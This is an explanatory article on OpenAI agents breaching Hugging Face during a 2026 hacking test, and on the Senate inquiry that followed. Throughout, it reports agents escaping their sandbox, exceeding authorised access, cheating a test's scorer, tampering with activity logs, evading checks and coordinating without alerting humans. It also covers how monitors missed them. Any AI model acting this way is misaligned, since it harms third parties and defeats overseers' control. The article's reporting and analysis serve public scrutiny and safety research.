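# Doubts about Senator Hawley's OpenAI investigation: Mother Jones, The Blaze and the record since

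## July 2026: how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

In September 2026 US Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an investigation into OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, over a breach two months earlier at Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. OpenAI was running them in a test of their hacking ability. Doubts about the investigation concerned whether Congress was really cracking down on OpenAI, and how much of the danger was real and how much was manufactured panic, stirred up or exaggerated by people who gain from it. Both questions depend on what the agents did in July, how far they got and what damage they caused.

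### The test

OpenAI measures what its models can do before it decides which safeguards to put on them. In this case it used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find a security flaw in software, exploit it and bring back a "flag", a scrap of data that proves the break-in. Many of the tasks are very hard, and for 198 of them, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before July, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not be used to break in.

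Two models took part in the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model that OpenAI released that month. The other was an internal research model without a public name, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and work alongside other agents. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its part, on 21 July, it called the research model "pre-release", which suggested a coming product. A week later, it clarified that the model was a prototype it had never meant to release. The prototype carried out most of the activity. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%, which included running code on a Hugging Face server and copying some private test data into a public dataset.

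OpenAI wanted to know the upper limit of the models' hacking ability, so it made them less likely to refuse such work and switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. The models also ran without the automatic review of agents' actions that customers' versions have, and without the software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

The remaining safeguard was containment. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off so that what runs inside it cannot affect outside systems. The sandboxes for this test had no direct internet connection, and the agents were supposed to work alone. But they shared one service, Artifactory, from which they could download ordinary software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, which was connected to the internet.

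### From the first messages to the escape

The trouble began during training, well before July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on 12 May in Artifactory, a package service, asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet. An internal OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time.

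On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. Responders investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory. They took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter controls, which wiped the message board. The leaders of the response did not understand what the board had been for. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

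The new controls held for about a day. Early on 8 July agents reached the public internet again, and over the next days they got through the rebuilt service using zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. On the evening of 8 July an agent with an unsolvable task started a second message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it.

On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, had left open to the internet, and used it as their base for what followed. Hugging Face corrected early reports that the agents had hacked Modal itself, saying that the weakness was in the customer's code and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

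### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working login credentials of Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The break-in itself began at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when an agent obtained secret credentials from a Hugging Face server. Shortly after 16:00, agents were running their own commands on the company's machines. Less than 13 hours after the first command, they had administrator-level access in more than one of its clusters, which are groups of servers that work as a unit. On 13 July they copied source code. Hugging Face's security team then cut their access, and the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day.

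Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 separate actions by the agents, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduced the company's summary of them. The actions span four and a half days, including the work on the outside base; the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems. They took 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677, or 44% of the total, on 11 July, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, so the total is a count of attempts rather than successful break-ins.

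The best source for the number of agents is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. A few declined and wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical.

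The attack was shrinking before Hugging Face ended it. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including those that had coordinated the rest. METR could not find out why.

### What the agents were after

Both companies at first said the agents had broken in to steal the answers to the test, ExploitGym, after inferring that Hugging Face might host them.

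According to METR's reading of the transcripts, the main purpose of the raid was to learn how the scoring worked so as to fool it, though a smaller number of agents did look for solutions to their own tasks. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already produce a correct answer to any task. But some had also read the research paper that describes the test, and concluded from it that the scoring program would check how an agent had obtained its flag and fail any that had cheated.

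The check did not exist. OpenAI's version of the scorer tested only for the flag, so the agents gained no marks from breaking into another company. Their aim was still to cheat on a test. Neither investigation found agents seeking money or trying to wreck Hugging Face's systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Forlini that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a mode that only simulates the result.

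### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It had notified law enforcement. It did not know which model powered the agents, but thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable model without safeguards.

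Hugging Face credited its own AI-based monitoring with catching the intruders. In a later timeline, it acknowledged that several of its security systems had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them enough weight or connected them at the time. After the attack, Hugging Face first tried to study the logs with models from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because requests to decode an attack look much like requests to carry one out. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

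For some days the press reported the breach as the work of unknown attackers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, described it as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack and did not mention a laboratory test.

OpenAI also did not know that its agents were behind the breach. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert because agents were breaking into its research network, but staff saw no link with Hugging Face. They found the link on 20 July. Files that the agents had stored with an outside service included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have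 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew the same sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave in August, but dated the first contact to 16 July.

The next day, 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a social media post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." The company's statement added that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but it gives OpenAI too much credit, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days before that alert and told the public three days before it.

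### What they reached, and the confirmed harm

Access and harm need separate accounts here, because the agents could have done far more than they did. OpenAI's August report gives the fullest list of what they reached at Hugging Face:

- They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, and had full control of at least one underlying machine.
- They took passwords and keys for databases, cloud accounts, the company's private network and its internal messaging.
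- They downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code.
- They altered one private repository and proposed a change to its code, which never went into any product.

The effect on customers was small by comparison. The only customer content that Hugging Face found the agents had opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches. No other models, datasets or software packages that customers use were affected. OpenAI's first statement said the agents took test solutions from Hugging Face's "production database", which suggests the company's main database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* points to Hugging Face's more exact account, in which the agents tried and failed to reach the main database but read a smaller internal one.

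The confirmed harm is stolen code and credentials, private test data copied out of the company (some of it into public datasets), and the work of rebuilding machines and replacing keys. This is a serious breach by the ordinary standards of computer security, but far from a catastrophe.

The attack also affected other services, though less severely. OpenAI counted four accounts, on four outside services, that agents had entered with exposed credentials during the attack. The breach of OpenAI's own research network was more serious. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster there and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

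### Whose word it rests on

Hugging Face independently established that the break-in happened, that automated agents carried it out, when it ended, and which customer data they touched. It also recovered some of the agents' logs from their outside base. Those logs contained answers submitted to the test, so OpenAI is not the only source of evidence that the agents meant to cheat, though Hugging Face called that motive an inference.

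OpenAI itself supplied all the information about how the sandboxes worked, which safeguards were off, what staff noticed in May and June, and when they understood it. METR and Redwood could test one part of the company's account, the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They read about 1,300 transcripts, largely with AI tools, and found that the agents openly acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. This supports OpenAI's claim that no human directed the attack. But OpenAI set the dates covered and could remove non-public information from the findings, and the inquiry did not cover the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's response.

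OpenAI itself reported some of the most damaging details, including the missed warnings and the download of the four code repositories, and a company has little reason to invent such facts. Its assurance that its own customers' data stayed safe is easier to doubt, because the claim serves OpenAI's interest and METR had no remit to check it.

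## July and August 2026: publicity stunt, careless engineering or loss of control?

OpenAI's admission on 21 July started an argument over how to explain the breach. Some critics thought the company was advertising how powerful its models were. Others thought it had presented ordinary engineering failures as a story about rogue AI, and a third group believed it had lost control of its models. For five weeks they all relied mostly on company statements and press reports. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, and outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day.

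### Advertising

Suspicion of a publicity stunt arose from the way OpenAI broke the news. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" in a LinkedIn post that The National (2026) quoted. She wrote that Hugging Face had caught a bot attack that turned out to be OpenAI's, yet OpenAI was presenting the affair as a partnership and the press was talking about "rogue" models.

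In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins described the statement as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, thought the incident made both companies look a little too good, because OpenAI could show off a frightening ability while appearing responsible and Hugging Face could promote open cooperation on safety.

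Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, linked the announcement to OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous to release. John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist quoted by Wilkins, saw that decision as the start of a pattern in which investors who hear how dangerous AI is also hear how powerful it is. Wilkins credited the GPT-2 warning with winning OpenAI a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, though the order of events alone does not establish that the warning led to the investment.

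Gebru, Hutchins and Ceylan objected to how OpenAI described the breach but did not deny that it had happened. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, saw users of the social network Bluesky make the stronger claim that the attack itself was a marketing stunt.

### Careless engineering

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* (2026), published in Lawfare, law professor Kate Klonick agreed that OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement and noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But she rejected the idea that OpenAI had staged the breach. She accused it of negligence, saying it had disabled its own safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed another business to harm, then described the result as models so capable that they broke out. She quoted Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called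 it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

Klonick used the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to sell its products. She worried that such criticism would mislead legislators. Two members of Congress had just unveiled a bill requiring large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. She thought that a kill switch was a remedy for an overly powerful machine, whereas the problem here was a company that cut corners. She wanted mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for in-house hacking tests. She pointed out that most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

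Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, went further in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), an interview of 3 September. She rejected words such as "rogue", "scheming" and "cheating". By her account, OpenAI trained the models to hack and to cooperate with each other, gave them an impossible task, put them in an insecure environment and did not watch them, and the agents then pursued the objective they had been trained to pursue. She said their chatter resembled the hacker forums of the early 2000s, possibly because the models were trained on them. The AI Now Institute highlighted her remark that talk of autonomy or intent was "a convenient framing" for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes the product look unstoppable.

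The day after OpenAI's admission, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an expert named Cools who made the same point. Cools argued that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that the AI had followed the instructions in its prompt.

### Loss of control

Two of the experts in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* disagreed about whether the agents did as instructed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," said Alan Woodward, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Surrey. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did not think the models had developed malicious goals of their own. But he thought the word "rogue" fitted because their behaviour had veered far from what OpenAI intended, and hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. In this sense, a developer loses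 control when it cannot keep a system within the limits it meant to set, whether or not the system has a mind.

Newton, whose fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, defended the same view in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Newton called the marketing-stunt theory ridiculous because the models had hacked one of OpenAI's partners, the company had failed to notice for days, and the police were involved. Newton thought a better version of the theory was that OpenAI might gain by presenting a security failure as proof of ability, but doubted that any such gain outweighed the risk of a model that its maker could not control. Newton answered the objection that software has no intentions by saying that a company under attack has little reason to care. Newton also saw no contradiction in holding AI companies responsible for what their models do while saying that the companies do not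 fully control them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also blamed both the company and the models. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, he described a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" on top of misalignment, or AI behaviour that departs from what its developers want.

Some safety experts thought the breach had crossed a limit in OpenAI's own rules, the Preparedness Framework. According to Platformer, the company had promised to halt development of a model that could find and exploit zero-days "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, until it had suitable safeguards. One breach is weak evidence for "many" systems, but OpenAI wrote in its August report that the agents could successfully attack hardened production environments, which is close to the rule's wording.

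### OpenAI's technical report

OpenAI investigated itself and hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its main findings. The most revealing part of the 37-page report is about training, because OpenAI searched millions of earlier runs, including the models' written reasoning, for the origins of the behaviour.

The models learn partly by reinforcement, in which they attempt tasks, are rewarded for success and become more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. One training task asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access, copied the original and was rewarded. In another task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which the website did not allow. It gained administrator rights over its environment, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that such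 cheating and probing became more common during the training that produced the research prototype. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. On 8 May an agent completing a spreadsheet could not open some linked files, and tried to break through Artifactory, the shared package service, to reach them. On 26 May agents in an unrelated project used other people's exposed login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a relay there to get onto the internet. OpenAI found no connection between that episode and the July breach. It called the breach "an outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI's own findings show that several of these factors were not rare, though the combination may have been. Further incidents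 came to light in September.

Impossible tasks certainly mattered, since the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

OpenAI then tested whether its usual safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products. The automatic reviewer available to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested it on. The monitoring of models' reasoning that the company introduced after the breach would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. These results come from OpenAI and are favorable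 to its products, but they are also an admission that the company had, or could have built, the means to stop the attack.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents or answer Forlini's question about it. Forlini also noted that OpenAI's report contained no computer code, unlike Hugging Face's account, none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier, and no full explanation of why staff let the tests continue after the June alert. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and said that a separate review of its procedures was still going on.

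### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI also invited outsiders to its offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked there for six days between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators were originally to spend two days with a few hundred transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen more systematically, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators estimated that the transcripts they ended up with covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's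 systems themselves.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for: whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out some of the questions that matter most to the dispute:

- whether the breach was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
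- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

OpenAI withheld the size of the agents' budgets and some details of the prototype's training, and allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that it knew of no important omissions beyond those marked in the text. The investigators also wrote that they knew a harsh report could discourage other companies from letting investigators in, and that this had influenced some of their drafting choices, though they stood by their conclusions.

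Their inquiry partly fills the gap that Forlini found. The agents were instructed to use one specified flaw in the target software and warned that any other method would fail. The agents understood this. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one reasoned. Another reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. A quarter were acting on an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Elsewhere on the message board, some agents ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. Agents also tampered with records of their actions and worked around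 automated checks, though the investigators saw little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

Ethical hesitation rarely changed what the agents did. In one exception, an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access, and dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be manipulation. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none of them did so.

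These counts are less reliable than they look. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, to read them. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

### The case against a stunt

The August findings count most against the theory that OpenAI staged the attack. To stage it, OpenAI would have had to know what its agents were doing, but on 17 July it was asking Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. People familiar with the investigation had already told Reuters that OpenAI noticed nothing until after the FBI had been notified, as Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported. The transcripts show agents choosing to attack Hugging Face for their own purposes, against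 their instructions. The attack also hurt OpenAI, which by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it.

The milder complaint, that OpenAI used a real failure to promote itself, is better supported. The August report introduced the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and recommended "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes". That advice may be sound, but OpenAI sells AI for that purpose. Still, a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to reveal that its staff had traced an alert to the right test in June and let the test continue. The breach was also awkward for Sam Altman, who, Axios noted, was in Washington in late July to press for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, the same one that had carried out the breach.

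### Bad engineering and dangerous models

OpenAI's report confirms much of what Klonick and Khlaaf alleged. Many separate tests shared one set of login details for Artifactory. The company ran its most persistent model without the monitoring that, by its own estimate, would have caught it. It also restarted the hacking tests within days of discovering that agents had taken over the service. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that "they probably should have figured out a way to air gap their test environment," or physically disconnect it from other networks.

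But some of the details need correcting. Khlaaf told PBS that there was no monitoring, but a monitoring tool raised the alarm in June, and the failure was in how people responded. She also said that OpenAI set an impossible task to see what would happen, but both August reports describe the impossible tasks as unintended. Klonick wrote that the models escaped because someone had left the door open, which is only half right. A safer design would not have let so much depend on one piece of software, but after the July rebuild, agents had to find zero-days to get through.

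Klonick's case against a kill switch also looks weaker after the report. OpenAI's list of repairs included a tool to find and halt tests quickly across the whole company, which suggests that it had lacked one. She was still right that a switch could not have been enough, because it is useless to a company that does not know its agents are loose.

The claim that the agents merely did what they were told is weak, because their instructions ruled out other methods, as many of them acknowledged. Khlaaf has a better argument, that training explains the behaviour without any need to suppose intent. OpenAI's examples support this, since they show the company rewarding agents for cheating. This explanation makes OpenAI responsible for the danger, but if a company can teach its models to break into things without meaning to or noticing, that is a reason for more concern about the models.

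Laboratories had run hacking tests of this sort for years, and Saxe considered OpenAI's exercise normal. But models had become capable enough to turn a flawed test into a break-in at another company. Either weaker models or a better sandbox would have reduced the danger. OpenAI's experiments are consistent with this, since changing the instructions and software was enough to make break-ins far rarer.

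### How much control OpenAI lost

OpenAI lost control in Hobbhahn's sense. Its agents took actions it had not authorised, on systems it had no right to access, and OpenAI did not realise the agents were its own until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in July that this was the highest level of autonomy yet seen in hacking by a language model. The transcripts support this assessment, since agents divided up the work and recruited each other.

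The loss of control was limited. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some of the remaining agents attributed the errors to maintenance and waited. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators did not report any wider aim. Experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the breach was far from the worst misbehaviour safety researchers feared. This is only partly reassuring, because the agents still broke into a company to get a test score.

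Cotra was much more alarmed. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. PBS asked Khlaaf about another of Cotra's remarks, that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Khlaaf replied that METR had speculated from messages and written reasoning without seeing system logs. That is too strong as a criticism of the inquiry, because the transcripts recorded the agents' actions as well as their reasoning, and Hugging Face had its own logs. It has more force against the takeover estimate, because the inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done anything worse.

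Khlaaf's other complaint, that OpenAI chose its own examiner and decided what to hand over, is fair, and METR did not present its work as a full investigation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had warned that the review would be brief and would not look for root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators looking for those causes to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents and run experiments that remove parts of the data to see what changes. As of August 2026, OpenAI had published the only account of how its models learned to behave this way.

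## September 2026: Hawley opens his investigation

Two weeks after OpenAI published its technical report, Senator Hawley wrote to Sam Altman to announce an investigation into both the breach and existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. Both subjects were in the title of his office's press release.

### The letter to Altman

Reports give different dates for the start of the investigation. Kapko (2026) wrote in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley sent the letter on a Tuesday, which would be 8 September. A Reuters story carried in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, dates the letter to 9 September, as does the file name of the copy Kapko linked to. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) that Hawley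 launched the investigation on Thursday 10 September. Hawley most likely dated the letter 9 September and announced it the next day.

Hawley gave Altman until 1 October, about three weeks, to answer 16 questions. According to Axios' *Scoop*, which obtained the letter first, they dealt with the breach and with the steps OpenAI took in response. The request for documents was broader. Between them, the press reports list:

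- internal communications and detailed technical information about the attack
- the reasoning behind the decisions of OpenAI's leaders
- the company's policies and procedures in general
- records of how it had handled rogue AI activity.

Hawley's main charge was that OpenAI had been "reckless". Axios linked the word to the company's failure to take more drastic action once its researchers knew agents were misbehaving, and Reuters linked it to the decision to keep testing. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* pointed out that the facts behind the charge come from OpenAI's own August report.

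Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known risk, so the charge depends on what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI says they saw the signs in May and June but did not understand what they meant, which sounds more like carelessness. Hawley's case is stronger for July. By 4 July staff had discovered that agents controlled the shared package service, yet OpenAI restarted its hacking tests within days. The Next Web said the useful questions were now why the tests restarted, who authorised this, and whether anyone told more senior staff about the May observation. The kind of internal communications Hawley requested could answer all three.

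Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, and that the investigators from METR and Redwood Research had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. Both complaints have a good basis, since OpenAI had not published the agents' instructions and the outside inquiry covered only the week of the attack.

In the letter, Hawley also raised the prospect of AI agents hacking into critical infrastructure, banks or utilities, and asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" The July breach at Hugging Face was on a smaller scale, but the question of liability applies to small breaches too. Kate Klonick had already argued in Lawfare that AI companies should be liable when their tests harm others.

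OpenAI did not respond to Axios. Its spokesperson Nate Evans later told the Associated Press that the breach was an important moment for AI safety and a warning about increasingly capable AI, and that OpenAI had investigated it extensively and published a detailed report. His statement did not address the charge of recklessness or the redactions. The Next Web noted that, since July, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models until security work was finished and had promised to monitor models' written reasoning throughout advanced training and use.

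### What Hawley could compel

Hawley wrote as chairman of the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, which is part of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. It is an unlikely body to examine an AI company's testing. The connection is disaster management, since an attack on power supplies or banks could cause the kind of emergency the subcommittee is meant to consider.

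Hawley sent an oversight letter, a legislator's written request for answers or documents, which does not by itself compel a response. It carried no penalty if OpenAI replied only in part or sent material it had already published. Hawley had used the same method a year earlier, when he demanded documents about chatbots from OpenAI and other companies (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). The Next Web warned that letters from Congress often produce documents that answer nothing.

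A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, with penalties for refusal. Hawley could seek one, but he needed either the consent of the subcommittee's senior Democrat or a way around it. The procedure is in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rules of Procedure for the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management* (2025):

1. The chairman notifies the senior Democrat of the planned subpoena. If the Democrat approves, or does not object within two days, the chairman may authorise it.
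2. If the Democrat objects, the members of the subcommittee can still authorise it by a vote.
3. The chairman then notifies the leading Republican and the leading Democrat on the full committee, and waits at least two more days. Those two can waive the delay, and the chairman can avoid it by certifying in writing that the subpoena is urgent.

Weekends do not count towards either waiting period. Without an objection, then, Hawley could have issued a subpoena in about a week.

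Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the full committee, needs nobody's consent under the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rules of Procedure* (2025). But he must notify the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters of Michigan, and normally wait 72 hours, not counting weekends. His power also covers depositions, in which a witness answers questions outside a hearing, while the subcommittee's rule mentions only hearings.

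Democrats seem unlikely to object to a subpoena for OpenAI, since many of them were demanding the same information. The rules therefore did little to stop Hawley from compelling answers. He chose to ask first, which is common in congressional investigations and still allows a subpoena if the answers are poor.

Hawley could also hold hearings, and the subcommittee needs only one member present to take sworn testimony. It held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's answers were due (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

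### Why September

Hawley wrote that he was acting "in light of new, disturbing evidence", which Axios took to mean the findings in OpenAI's August report. But more evidence came out the same week. Researchers had found that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to communicate without permission. Reuters counted a German-language wiki and more than ten other sites, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

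Accounts differ on how serious this was. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called it "hijacking public websites to coordinate rogue operations". TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the activity as closer to spam than to hacking. Even if TechSpot is right, the discovery was awkward for OpenAI, which two weeks earlier had called the July breach "an outlier scenario". Messages on a wiki do far less damage than stolen credentials, but they are further evidence that agents were getting around their restrictions in more places than the company had reported. Reuters took the discovery as a sign that the full extent of the hacking might still be unknown, and noted that Anthropic and Meta had reported breaches by their own agents since July.

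On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" and of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. The post spread widely because of his claim that people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

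Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed. He wrote that safeguards for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, were lacking. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

Hawley cited these warnings in his letter to Altman, writing that "three Anthropic researchers" had that week given a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. Reuters counted only two researchers whose warnings had gone viral, and Kapko, who named Coxon and Hubinger, attributed the figure to Hubinger alone. A third researcher may have given a similar estimate. But Coxon's best-known sentence was about what other people in the industry believed, and it gave a nearer date and no probability.

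Hawley took the warnings as a reason to treat the breach as part of a larger danger. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* also presented the investigation as a response to those concerns. A senator can reasonably take notice when people who build a technology call it deadly, particularly after one company's agents have broken into another. Still, the two halves of the investigation need different evidence. OpenAI's records could show who allowed the tests to continue in July, and they might show how seriously its leaders took estimates like Hubinger's and whether their decisions reflected this. The records could not establish whether Hubinger's estimate was right, because it is a personal judgement about systems that did not yet exist.

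### The other inquiries

Other officials had written to OpenAI before Hawley. On 31 July Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked for a briefing on behalf of the House Homeland Security Committee. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they said they were concerned that OpenAI's models had overcome their controls and that the company had apparently failed to notice in real time. The committee Democrats' press release, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, quotes their view that "Safety, security, and innovation must coexist."

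State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, followed on 4 August. Brenna Bird of Iowa was among those who signed a joint letter to OpenAI about the "multi-day hacking intrusion" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Whitford (2026), in *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*, counted 15 attorneys general behind the inquiry, all Republicans. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, according to The Next Web. This matters for any later case because investigators cannot use deleted logs.

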